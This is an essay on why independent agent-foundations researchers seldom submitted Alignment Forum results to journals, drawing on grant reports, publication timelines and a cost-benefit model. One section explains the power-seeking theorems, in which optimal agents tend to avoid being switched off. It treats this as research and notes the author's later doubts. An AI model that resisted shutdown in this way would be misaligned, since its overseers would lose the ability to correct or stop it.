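# Why independent agency theorists rarely submitted forum results to journals

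## Independent agency theory and the ways it can be published

Agency theory, also known as agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents are, how they reason and decide, and when they arise. An agent here is anything that seems to pursue goals based on some picture of its surroundings: a person, a company, a chess program, perhaps a bacterium. Many people who work on agency theory worry about advanced AI and want a theory of such systems before the world depends on them. From about 2018, they usually posted new definitions and theorems on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and for years they submitted few of them to journals or conferences. This has since changed somewhat. For example, work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and decide when an agent cannot settle on one probability distribution, appeared in a machine learning journal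 in 2025.

People have offered four explanations: funders did not ask for papers, turning a post into a paper took too much work, few reviewers knew the subject, and comments on the forum already gave authors most of what peer review would have.

### A bacterium and a sugar cube

In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, the theorist John Wentworth began with the example of *E. coli*. These bacteria will converge on a sugar cube dropped into their tray. At that scale a cell's reading of the sugar level is very noisy, so the cell has to compare readings over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, but when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. In Wentworth's simplified account, a molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it meets sugar and loses them at a steady rate, and a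 further mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to its baseline if the sugar level stays constant. That number therefore follows changes in the sugar level.

Biologists describe all this by saying that the cell gathers information, keeps a model of its world and makes decisions. But their equations contain only chemical quantities that raise and lower each other, and there is no agreed way to get from those to a goal or a model. One question in agency theory is therefore in what sense the bacterium wants sugar. Wentworth's post *Selection Theorems* asks, more abstractly, what kind of mathematical object a goal is. It could be a function that scores the outcomes of bets, states of the world, or whole histories, and different theories implicitly assume different answers.

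Some of the answers are theorems, and studying real systems can reveal where their assumptions are too strong. The "coherence theorems" imply that if nobody can drain a trader of money, the trader must act as if maximising expected utility. Wentworth pointed out on AXRP that a financial market can be equally hard to exploit without having a utility function, because the prices at which it will trade depend on how wealth has moved among its members. The theorems assume that preferences do not depend on how the current state was reached.

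*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the field its name and an early list of problems, including decision theory, realistic world-models and uncertainty about logical facts. The field still has no settled boundaries.

### Who counts as independent

Here, an independent researcher is someone who lives on grants, donations or a small nonprofit's payroll, with no university or company post that rewards papers. Wentworth is the clearest case. He quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he reported earning about $90,000 for the year, having his own research agenda, and publishing most of his work on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong. He used "independent" in that post to mean self-employed.

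*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) asks how sure a reasoner should be of a mathematical fact it has not yet worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory gives a silly answer, because if the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper instead treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and constructs an algorithm whose prices no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. If late digits of π are hard to predict, a reasoner using this algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to any one of them being a 7.

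All five authors gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, as their affiliation. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Scott Garrabrant, the primary author, as full-time research staff. Nate Soares took part in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session in October 2016, as executive director, and Jessica Taylor took part as a research fellow. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a research associate and did not join the staff until June 2017. It is therefore almost accurate to call the group "MIRI staff", but wrong to call them "independent" in Wentworth's sense.

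Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist most closely tied to infra-Bayesianism, is harder to classify. The research training programme MATS introduces Kosoy on its *Agent Foundations* page as a MIRI research associate. MIRI's team page does too, and also lists a job as an algorithm engineer at a company. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request for a small research group called CORAL, Kosoy put the past year's spending at about $400,000, which came from a British government research agency, a donor lottery, two grantmaking funds and MIRI. MIRI and one of the funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, paid Kosoy directly. More recently Kosoy has also become a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, with a thesis on the same research, and so now has a position in which publishing papers is rewarded.

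The broad definition covers all of these people for at least part of the period, provided MIRI did not reward its staff for papers as a university would. MIRI's staff also had a separate reason to withhold results, because the institute announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would share less of its research by default. That policy could explain why a result never became public, but it does not explain why an author who had already posted a theorem publicly did not send it to a journal.

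### How the Alignment Forum works

The forum grew out of a smaller site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI launched on 18 March 2015 after several months of private use. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) listed early posts such as "An implementation of modal UDT". According to *Welcome new contributors*, many of the site's first users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from LessWrong, then a group blog.

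LessWrong's developers built the replacement. They announced a beta version on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site, and launched it on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) explained that the new site would absorb the old one's posts. It was also meant to have a wider scope. The developers regarded agent foundations as one of several approaches to alignment, and in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* they said they wanted people working on different approaches to talk to each other.

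Only a small group can post freely to the forum, though anyone can read it. The site's FAQ of August 2021, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's work. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member; several existing members have to be keen on the candidate's work. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the piece or, since 2021, submit it directly to the forum and wait perhaps a few days for a decision.

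Every forum post also appears on LessWrong, where any registered user can reply. The forum shows comments by members and any LessWrong comments that members have promoted. Each site tallies votes separately, so an author can distinguish the specialists' opinion from that of the larger crowd.

The founders thought a forum was more likely than a journal to serve the young field well. In their FAQ, they call the site a "publication destination" and say they hope it will become the field's archive. At least one user expected some of the work to be published elsewhere later. During the beta, this user complained at length about the equation editor, partly because parts of the forum's essays would eventually go into "actual papers".

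### Posts, preprints and papers

A forum result is a definition, theorem or framework that its author first made public in a post or series of posts. It can later be published in several other forms, which differ in who looks at the work before it appears and in what the author has at the end. The waiting times below are typical but vary a good deal.

| Form | Who checks it | Usual wait | What the author gains |
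|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Nobody in advance for members; a member or administrator for others; readers afterwards | None to a few days | Quick comments, standing among specialists |
| Preprint | Moderators, for type and basic standard | Days | A citable paper that academics can find |
| Non-archival workshop paper | A few reviewers, usually lightly | One to three months | Some feedback, a talk or poster, freedom to submit elsewhere |
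| Conference paper | Several reviewers and a programme committee | Four to six months | An archival publication, a line on a CV |
| Journal article | Expert referees, often over several rounds | Many months, sometimes years | An archival publication, usually with closer checking of proofs |

"Archival" means that the journal or the conference proceedings keep a reviewed, permanent version of record.

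A preprint is a paper on a public server without peer review. The main server for mathematics and computer science is arXiv, whose volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is of a type and standard that arXiv accepts. They do not referee it or give feedback. Until January 2026, first-time authors needed only an email account at a university or research institute, but now they need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv still automatically endorses mathematicians who have both an institutional address and a paper that a co-author has already submitted. Someone who works alone on a grant may well have neither. According to The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section has also stopped taking position papers that no journal or conference has accepted, and a moderator could easily take a conceptual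 essay on agency for a position paper. These changes came too late to explain what authors did in 2018 or 2021.

Conference review is slower than posting on a forum but faster than review in mathematics. The *Call For Papers 2026* from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, lists a deadline of 6 May for full papers and a decision date of 24 September, about four and a half months later. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

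Journals take papers all year round, and authors who publish in them can still reach a conference audience. According to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), the conference gave places at its meeting to 88 papers from three journals, including 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### When submitting is worth the author's while

Suppose an author has posted a result and wonders whether to send it to a reviewed venue. A simple rule captures most of what bears on the choice. The author submits if

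p·b + f > c

where p is the chance of acceptance, b the author's own benefit from acceptance, f the value of the reviewers' feedback, and c the cost of conversion and review. Conversion is the labour of turning a post into a paper: rewriting, full proofs, related work, citations, typesetting. The feedback term stands outside the multiplication because reviewers send comments on rejected papers too.

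Here is an example with invented numbers, all in days of the author's working time. A doctoral student and a grant-funded researcher have proved the same theorem and would write the same paper.

| | Doctoral student | Grant-funded researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance, p | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Benefit from acceptance, b | 200 | 40 |
| Value of feedback, f | 5 | 5 |
| Cost, c | 30 | 30 |
| p·b + f | 55 | 15 |
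| Decision | Submit | Leave it as a post |

The student and the researcher differ only in b, the value of an accepted paper. For the student, it is a thesis chapter and a better chance at the next job, while the researcher's funder has already read the post. Under the rule, p, the chance of acceptance, must exceed (c − f)/b, which is 12.5% for the student and 62.5% for the researcher. The researcher would need to be fairly confident of acceptance before starting to write.

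Each of the four explanations involves one or two of these terms. Funding that doesn't depend on papers lowers b, and heavy rewriting raises c. Reviewers who don't know the subject lower p, and probably f, since their comments will be less useful. Good forum comments also lower f, because f includes only what reviewers would add to them.

The rule treats submission as a single attempt, which is a bit unfair to journals and conferences, because most of the work comes before the first submission and a rejected paper can go elsewhere. If 25 of the 30 days go into writing and 5 into each round of review, the grant-funded researcher who submits once ends up 15 days worse off on average. Being willing to try a second venue halves the expected loss to 7.5 days. The researcher has to be willing to go through four rounds before the expected gain outweighs the time spent, and then only if every round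 of comments is as useful as the last. At NeurIPS's pace, four rounds take about a year and a half.

The rule also omits the benefit to other researchers. A reviewed paper may reach people who never open the forum, and they can cite it and rely on its proofs with less checking of their own. If acceptance were worth 80 days to these readers, the total return in the invented example would be 0.25 × (40 + 80) + 5 = 35 days, more than the 30 days that submission takes. The field would gain from the submission even though the author would lose by it. An author who cares about the field, as many alignment theorists do, will count some of that benefit as a reason to submit. Wentworth, for example, described his problems as central to the future of humanity. How much of the benefit such authors count depends on whether they think the people who could use the work read journals or the forum.

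## Which forum results became papers

The best-known results in agency theory have had very different fates. One reached a journal after five years, several became preprints and stopped there, and one never became a paper at all. These eight frameworks are the usual examples:

- Logical induction is the method described above for putting probabilities on unproved mathematical statements.
- The power-seeking theorems give conditions under which the best strategy for most goals is to keep many options open.
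- Infra-Bayesianism gives an agent a set of probability distributions instead of one, and rates each action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.
- A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are an agent's options, whose columns are the possible states of its environment, and whose entries are the worlds that result.
- Finite factored sets are a way to infer from data which variables come before which, even when some variables are functions of others.
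- Factored space models extend finite factored sets to causes at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the objects in it.
- Selection theorems are results about what a system must be like if evolution, training or a market has selected it for doing well.
- A natural latent is a hidden quantity that accounts for everything two parts of a system have in common, and that an observer could work out from either part alone.

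| Framework | First public version | First preprint | First archival version | Years from first to archival | Authors' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | August 2016 (talk) | September 2016 | July 2017 (short version) | 1 | MIRI staff and an associate |
| Power-seeking theorems | December 2019 | December 2019 | December 2021 | 2 | Lead author a doctoral student |
| Infra-Bayesianism | August 2020 | May 2024 | Summer 2025 | 5 | Kosoy a MIRI research associate at first, a doctoral student by 2025 |
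| Cartesian frames | October 2020 | September 2021 | None known | 6 so far | Garrabrant on MIRI's staff |
| Finite factored sets | May 2021 | September 2021 | None known | 5½ so far | Garrabrant on MIRI's staff |
| Selection theorems | September 2021 | None known | None known | 5 so far | Wentworth on grants |
| Natural latents | December 2023 | September 2025 | None known | 3 so far | Wentworth and David Lorell on grants |
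| Factored space models | December 2024 | December 2024 | None known | 2 so far | Garrabrant with several co-authors, some at universities |

Only five of the eight began as forum posts and are forum results in the strict sense. Logical induction is older than the Alignment Forum. Slides by Garrabrant and colleagues are dated 6 August 2016, and MIRI announced the full paper and an abridged version five weeks later in *New paper* (2016). A short version then appeared in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. Alexander Turner released the power-seeking theorems as a preprint and a forum post within days of each other, and factored space models came out as a preprint.

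### Reviewed after five years

Infra-Bayesianism is the only one of the five with an archival publication. Its first post went up on 26 August 2020, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. Kosoy had already written papers. When AXRP (2021) interviewed Kosoy the following March, the host mentioned three of them, then spent the episode on the forum posts Kosoy had written with Alexander Appel.

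The first preprint, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, followed on 9 May 2024 and was also Kosoy's master's thesis. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* received the paper in November 2024 and a revision in April 2025, and published it that July (Kosoy 2025, first page). *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy 2025) appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) that summer.

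Review took up little of the five years. The journal published the paper about eight months after submission, whereas the first preprint came three years and eight months after the first post. Any explanation of the delay therefore has to focus on the time before there was a paper to submit.

A second COLT paper by Kosoy, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), is better described as related to infra-Bayesianism than as part of it, though it is sometimes counted as infra-Bayesian. Both theories are about agents with incomplete models of the world. In the forum post announcing the paper, *Paper Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy explained that infra-Bayesianism ties its treatment of the gaps in those models closely to the agent's reward, and that the new theory was meant to avoid this. Work on infra-Bayesianism itself continues. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak,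 2026) gives a fast learning algorithm for a special case of the journal paper's problem. It is a preprint from October 2026, too recent for the lack of a reviewed version to be meaningful.

Forum results are not the only ones that took several years to reach a journal. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 and came out in a journal in 2020, according to the notes in Riedel and Deibel's database of AI safety research. But it was a finished paper from the start, so its three-year delay is more comparable to the fourteen months between infra-Bayesianism's preprint and its journal publication.

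### Preprint only

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented Cartesian frames to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames*, which appeared in September 2021, eleven months after the first post. People sometimes wrongly describe the framework as work that never left the forum. Finite factored sets went from post to preprint in four months, and Garrabrant discussed the framework in between, in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). Natural latents took 21 months.

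None of the three has a known archival version. Neither does *Factored space models*, by Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, which the IT University of Copenhagen's research catalogue lists as a working paper. Some of its authors held university posts, yet it has gone two years without a reviewed version, which suggests that independence does not explain every case.

A preprint may also cover only part of what was on the forum. *Cartesian Frames* describes itself in its first footnote as a fragment of the framework and directs readers to the forum for the rest. Similarly, a note the authors later added to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* advises newcomers to start elsewhere because the notation is obsolete, but says the sequence has some results not covered anywhere else. The dates in the table therefore show when the first piece of each framework appeared in a given form, not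 when the whole framework did.

### Never written up

Selection theorems are the only entry with neither a preprint nor a reviewed paper. It is less clear what a paper on them would have contained, because Wentworth's post mostly proposed a research programme. It described a type of theorem, gave existing examples and asked other people to prove more. Reviewers looking for new proofs would have had little to assess, but the post could have become a survey or a position paper.

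Four of the five frameworks that began on the forum have at least a preprint, so most of this work did not stay there. Only one has been through peer review, and it took a long time to reach that stage.

These five frameworks are a small sample, and not a random one, because they are the ones people still talk about. An author is more likely to write up an idea that attracted attention, and co-authors are more likely to offer help with it. I would guess that well under four in five of the less famous results became preprints, but nobody seems to have counted.

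### Counts of posts and papers

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a count. Its dataset contains all 2,138 Alignment Forum posts up to 21 March 2022, excluding event notices, and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. The team started the arXiv list from a 2020 bibliography and added papers from other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches. There are about three posts for every preprint.

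The ratio is less informative than it looks. The number of preprints on their list dropped sharply after 2019, and they suspected that their search had missed recent ones. To check, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section. When the papers it found were included, the number of preprints grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

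Their breakdown by subject is more useful here. They had a language model turn each item's title and abstract (or opening paragraphs, for posts without an abstract) into a list of numbers, then an algorithm sorted the items into five groups by similarity. They named one group of 988 items "alignment foundations" after looking at who wrote most of it. Theoretical groups like this one leaned towards the forum, while the two applied groups leaned towards arXiv.

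This supports the idea that theorists in particular published on the forum, but it does not show that independent researchers did so because they were independent. Stuart Armstrong, the most prolific author in the group with 154 items, worked at an Oxford University institute for most of those years. Garrabrant had 95 items, Abram Demski of MIRI 94, Wentworth 57, and "Diffractor", Appel's name on the forum, 44. These five authors account for up to 45% of the group, so the habits of a few people could produce much of the pattern. The group sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 posts and preprints that the paper reports, so exact shares calculated from them would be unreliable.

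Kirchner and colleagues did not match posts with papers. They would count Cartesian frames as a series of posts and again as a single preprint, without linking the two. Preprints are also not peer-reviewed, so the comparison does not show which forum results reached journals.

Riedel and Deibel tried to collect every traditionally formatted paper that safety organisations, including MIRI, produced between 2016 and 2020, and their database has about 360. They left blog posts out of their analysis. The database contains 106 Alignment Forum posts, but these got in more or less by accident, so the ratio of posts to papers is meaningless. Their dates also make work that took years to publish look new, because they date a preprint by its first appearance but move it to the year of publication once a journal accepts it.

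A more recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers reviewed papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three largest machine learning conferences from 2019 through the summer of 2026. Based on titles and abstracts, the model marked 2,328 as AI safety papers. It put 27 of those (1.2%) under agent foundations and 657 under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

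Twenty-seven papers in about seven and a half years is very few, but the count covers only these three conferences. It excludes TARK, COLT, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and philosophy journals. Of the work in the table above, only the power-seeking theorems appeared at one of the three conferences. The count also does not show how many of the 27 papers had independent authors or began as forum posts.

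### What to divide by

The share of forum results that became papers depends heavily on which posts count as results. Most forum posts were never candidates for a journal, because they were questions, replies, reading lists, half-formed ideas or announcements. Counting them all would make almost anyone with a blog, including mathematicians at universities, look reluctant to publish.

Kosoy's LessWrong profile lists twenty posts between July 2021 and April 2025. Two of them, or 10%, announce the preprints that became the journal paper and the COLT paper.

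But only six of the twenty posts present or announce new mathematics. The others include job advertisements, a prize, essays on strategy and a question about skincare products. Three of the six cover a single theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy posted on 30 November 2021, with its proofs in two further posts within about two minutes. Counting those three as one leaves four pieces of mathematical work, two of which have been peer reviewed, so the rate for the same person over the same period becomes 50%.

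Both figures are rough. Someone else might count the long overview of Kosoy's research agenda as a fifth piece of work, and including the original 2020 sequence, which falls outside the period, would lower the rate. Substantial results, meaning theorems or frameworks that could each fill a paper, are still the sensible denominator, but somebody has to read the posts to decide which ones qualify, and two readers will disagree.

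Even the number of forum results that became papers is easy to get wrong, because a result can be renamed before it reaches a journal. In *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, the post announcing the thesis, Kosoy noted that the thesis title used "imprecise" instead of "infra-Bayesian". Appel and Kosoy then switched to "robust". Anyone who searched journal titles for "infra-Bayesian" would find neither paper and conclude that nothing had been published.

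### Rejections that nobody sees

A forum result that never became a paper may still have been submitted, since journals do not publish lists of what they reject. Among the large machine learning conferences, ICLR makes rejected submissions public, but NeurIPS does so only if the authors agree. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Kosoy tried another venue in the six months between the infra-Bayesian paper's preprint and its submission to the journal.

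Four frameworks in the table have a preprint and no known archival version. If the authors had sent each one to a single venue with a 25% chance of acceptance, roughly the rate at NeurIPS, and the decisions were independent, all four would have been rejected with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If the authors had submitted nothing, there would certainly be no reviewed versions. The lack of reviewed versions is therefore only about three times as likely if they never submitted as it is if they submitted each framework once. If they had submitted each one twice, the ratio would be about ten to one.

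That is weak evidence that authors did not submit. A reader who commented on the post about Kosoy's thesis described work that "avoids or fails the publication process" because its authors lack guidance and experience. Funding that does not depend on papers could explain why an author avoids journals, but it would not explain a rejection, which has more to do with how the paper was written and who reviewed it.

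## Grants that did not require papers

The funding explanation assumes that people write papers when their pay or promotion depends on them, and that independent theorists lived on grants that did not require papers. If both are true, these theorists wrote fewer papers than they would have in university posts. The second assumption is easier to check because the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid several of them, used to publish its reasons for making grants.

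### A day to apply, a month to wait

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth wrote that each grant application took about a day's attention and that decisions typically came in about a month. Applying for several months' income was therefore probably less work than turning one theorem into a paper.

The figure of one day leaves out most of the preparation, though. Wentworth expected applicants to have already posted their research strategy online, with examples and the intuitions behind it. He also passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, of what usually got an alignment researcher a grant: an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or online writing that showed a grasp of the problem. Wentworth thought most newcomers would rely on the last of these, and gave LessWrong posts and comments as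 the central example.

So the grants did reward writing, and a good forum post could help bring in the next year's income. Once the managers had read the post, a journal version of the same result would add little. This is part of why b, in the rule for when to submit, was low for papers.

### What the fund's managers cited

Wentworth called his account speculative, and nobody at the fund had endorsed it. The fund's own reports mostly agree with it. The table lists six of its grants to people working on agency theory or close to it, and a seventh, Wentworth's from late 2021, that it recommended to a private funder instead of paying for it from its own donations:

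| Recipient and date | Amount | What the managers cited | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth, November 2019 | $30,000 | Testimonials, and researchers' replies to his forum posts | Not mentioned |
| Daniel Demski, November 2019 | $30,000 | Testimonials, and ideas developed at MIRI's summer programmes | The application planned one |
| Alexander Turner, January 2020 | $30,000 | Earlier work, clear explanations on the forum, other researchers' praise | Not mentioned |
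| Vanessa Kosoy, November 2020 | $100,000 | References, forum posts and comments | Not mentioned |
| Adam Shimi, April 2021 | $60,000 | Forum posts, a doctorate, weekly mentoring | Earlier papers counted as evidence of skill |
| John Wentworth, April 2021 | $35,000 | Earlier posts, and the opinion of MIRI researchers | Not mentioned |
| John Wentworth, late 2021 | $50,000 | Track record | Not mentioned |

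One of the main reasons Habryka (2019) gave for Wentworth's first grant was the response to his forum posts. A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's report *November 2020* (2020), Habryka admitted that he did not fully understand Kosoy's research agenda. He relied instead on references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and some independent researchers, and noted that Kosoy had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the forum.

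Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher who was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report that he would have backed Wentworth even without finding the current project exciting. He thought people who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure" so that they could pursue ideas that others did not find promising. University tenure usually takes years of publications, whereas Wentworth had been on grants for about a year and a half. Hubinger added that Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also at MIRI, thought highly of Wentworth's work, so the fund was getting expert opinions on it without journal review.

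Habryka also had doubts about peer review's effect on alignment research. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, he recalled several conversations with authors who had removed their papers' most important contributions to alignment during review. Often they also had to add material that was likely to confuse readers, such as simulations with obvious outcomes. Habryka had helped build the Alignment Forum, the field's main place to publish, and he also helped manage the fund, a main source of the field's grants. When a member of the public asked the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) that December what its managers would do with a billion dollars, Habryka's answer included roughly $100 million over ten years for expanding LessWrong and the EA Forum and paying researchers who worked mainly on them.

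Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, set a higher bar for independent work and paid more attention to papers than some other managers did. When assessing Shimi, Gleave gave credit for publishing at good computer science conferences but worried that the papers had only six citations. Gleave renewed a grant to Joe Collman, who studied ways of supervising AI through debate, but warned that "concrete output" would count for more next time (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Gleave did not say whether that meant papers.

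One grant came close to requiring public discussion online. Habryka wrote that he probably would not have recommended funding David Manheim, a policy researcher, without Manheim's record of such discussion, and would hesitate to do so again if it stopped. Habryka also listed among Manheim's achievements a paper with Garrabrant that had grown out of a very terse forum post by Garrabrant, so turning a post into a paper could evidently count in someone's favour.

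The fund also paid people to write papers when they asked. In 2019 it gave Jaspreet Pannu $18,000 to turn an internal report on antiviral drugs into two peer-reviewed publications. In 2021, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, it gave James Smith $8,324 to publish a paper on biological risk and open science. Biosecurity researchers and officials read journals, so papers were easier to justify in that field.

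This evidence supports the premise about grants, at least for this fund. Its managers sometimes welcomed or paid for papers, but they did not require theorists to write any. However, the reports cover only successful applications, so they cannot show whether the fund ever rejected a theorist for lack of publications.

### Other funders, and what has changed

Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, did look at papers. Before giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it asked outside academics to review some of the institute's papers, and it had serious reservations after reading the reviews. In 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. These reviews gave MIRI a reason to write up its results properly, but Open Philanthropy arranged them itself, so a preprint would do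 as well as a journal article.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly supports organisations and publishes little about its reasons for funding them. Some of its money reached individuals through the Long-Term Future Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave that fund $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether funders expected more papers in 2025 and 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund made public reports optional for its grantees in 2021, and its chair, Asya Bergal, then expected to write only one-sentence summaries for most grants. Such summaries rarely show what persuaded the fund's managers. The mix of funders has changed, since Kosoy's group now has money from a British government agency. But Kosoy's doctorate is a reason to publish regardless of what funders want, so the recent infra-Bayesian papers are weak evidence that grantmakers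 have become stricter.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner posted on the same forum as Wentworth and had grants from the same fund, but was also a doctoral student at Oregon State University. His power-seeking theorems appeared at NeurIPS in December 2021.

They are about Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards. Each one has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time.

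A hypothetical robot stands in front of two doors. If it goes through the left one, someone switches it off permanently. The right one leads through a corridor to a workshop and a garden, and the robot stays forever in whichever it enters. The robot is extremely patient, so in effect only the reward of its final state matters.

There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states ("off", workshop and garden), using each reward once. The left door is best only in the two where "off" has the reward of 3. In the other four, the robot should go right.

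The argument does not depend on these particular rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes the left door best, swapping the rewards of "off" and the workshop makes the right door best. Each assignment that favours the left door therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so the right door is at least as good in at least half of all assignments. With one way to be off and nine places to go instead, the right door would be best in nine cases out of ten.

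*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) extends this reasoning to much larger environments. It also measures the power of a state, which is roughly the best long-run reward the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 1/2 with one final state to choose from, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

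Optimal agents do not seek power by definition. A counterexample in the paper shows this, because the action leading to more power is optimal less often. In a version with the same numbers, a robot can go to a hall or straight to a corridor. It can stay in the hall forever or continue from there to the corridor, so the hall leaves it three final states and has a power of 3/4, while the corridor has 2/3. But going to the hall first is optimal only if the hall is the best place to stay, which is true for 1/3 of goals. For the other 2/3, going there wastes time.

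The first forum post, "Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs", appeared in December 2019, the same month as the preprint. The main results then assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. In 2021, Turner posted stronger versions on the forum that used the swapping argument to remove that assumption, and the conference paper included them. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also contains the counterexample, so the paper counted towards a degree as well as a publication list.

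Turner has since come to doubt the paper, and has written of fantasising about retracting it. The theorems describe optimal policies, whereas training produces systems that may be far from optimal and may not pursue reward at all. Turner did not dispute the proofs, but worried that people were wrongly citing the theorems as evidence about real trained systems. Acceptance at NeurIPS had not settled how much the result mattered for AI safety.

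### Comparing Turner with Wentworth

In the spring of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 and Wentworth $35,000 in the same round. Turner's theorems were at a major conference by the end of the year, while Wentworth's selection theorems, posted that September, never became a paper. The grants clearly did not prevent anyone from publishing. Turner's January 2020 grant, which did not require papers, even paid tuition for a degree that rewarded them.

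But Turner and Wentworth differed in more than the doctorate. NeurIPS reviewers regularly work with Markov decision processes, so they could see what Turner's theorems claimed without first learning a new framework. That raised p, the chance of acceptance. Turner also had an academic supervisor among the co-authors, which probably made the paper easier to write. Wentworth's post was mostly a research programme and would have been hard to submit anywhere as it stood.

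In the earlier invented example, even the doctoral student would not submit with a 10% chance of acceptance, and even the grant-funded researcher would submit with a 70% chance. Either the doctorate or the familiar mathematics could explain the contrast between Turner and Wentworth, and comparing only two people cannot show which. A better test would be to look at doctoral students working on unfamiliar frameworks, or grant-funded theorists proving results about Markov decision processes.

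Pay is not the only reason people write papers. Four of the five frameworks that began on the forum became preprints, mostly without financial pressure, presumably because their authors wanted academics to read and cite the work. Funding seems to better explain why so many of them stopped at the preprint, since submitting to a journal takes more effort and mainly adds a credential.

### Should grants depend on papers?

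David Krueger, an academic who set up an AI safety lab at Cambridge in 2021, had urged alignment researchers outside academia to write for machine learning venues. They replied that they lacked the time and the motivation. Krueger concluded that this was an incentive problem and that funders should make funding conditional on "legible" outputs, meaning work that outsiders can follow and assess.

Requiring papers as a condition of funding would almost certainly have produced them, but one critic asked whether they would be worth more than what the researchers would have done instead. Thousands of people already had funding that depended on legible output, and the critic questioned the value of adding a dozen more. Another reader answered that those thousands were not being paid to produce the right kinds of output. The conference count partly supports this answer, since only about 1% of the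 safety papers counted were about agent foundations.

The more serious objection to requiring papers is that it would change the research itself. A critic who worked on alignment full time, and had published no peer-reviewed papers on it, thought the effort of getting into machine learning conferences would at least halve some people's useful work. The loss would be even greater if trying to get in influenced which problems they chose. Academics complain of similar effects at universities, where researchers chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers.

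The size of this effect depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose a fund will renew a researcher's grant for another year, about 250 working days, only if a paper is accepted. In the earlier example, that raises the value of acceptance from 40 days to 290. The researcher would now submit anything with more than about a 9% chance of acceptance. Switching from a topic with a 25% chance to one with a 50% chance would be worth about 73 days instead of 10. A theorist with an unfamiliar framework would be under heavy pressure to drop it.

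Wentworth has made a related argument that government money would be worse for alignment than no money. In his view, officials who do not understand the field would defer to its recognised experts, and work that impressed the average researcher would crowd out useful work. Someone replied that France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded research posts and has done extremely well in pure mathematics. The example is fair, but it also fits Hubinger's idea of tenure, because researchers in permanent posts do not need another paper to keep their salaries.

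One of Krueger's supporters made the good point that publication is a public good, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little. The grant-funded researcher in the earlier example, who would lose 15 days by submitting, is one such case.

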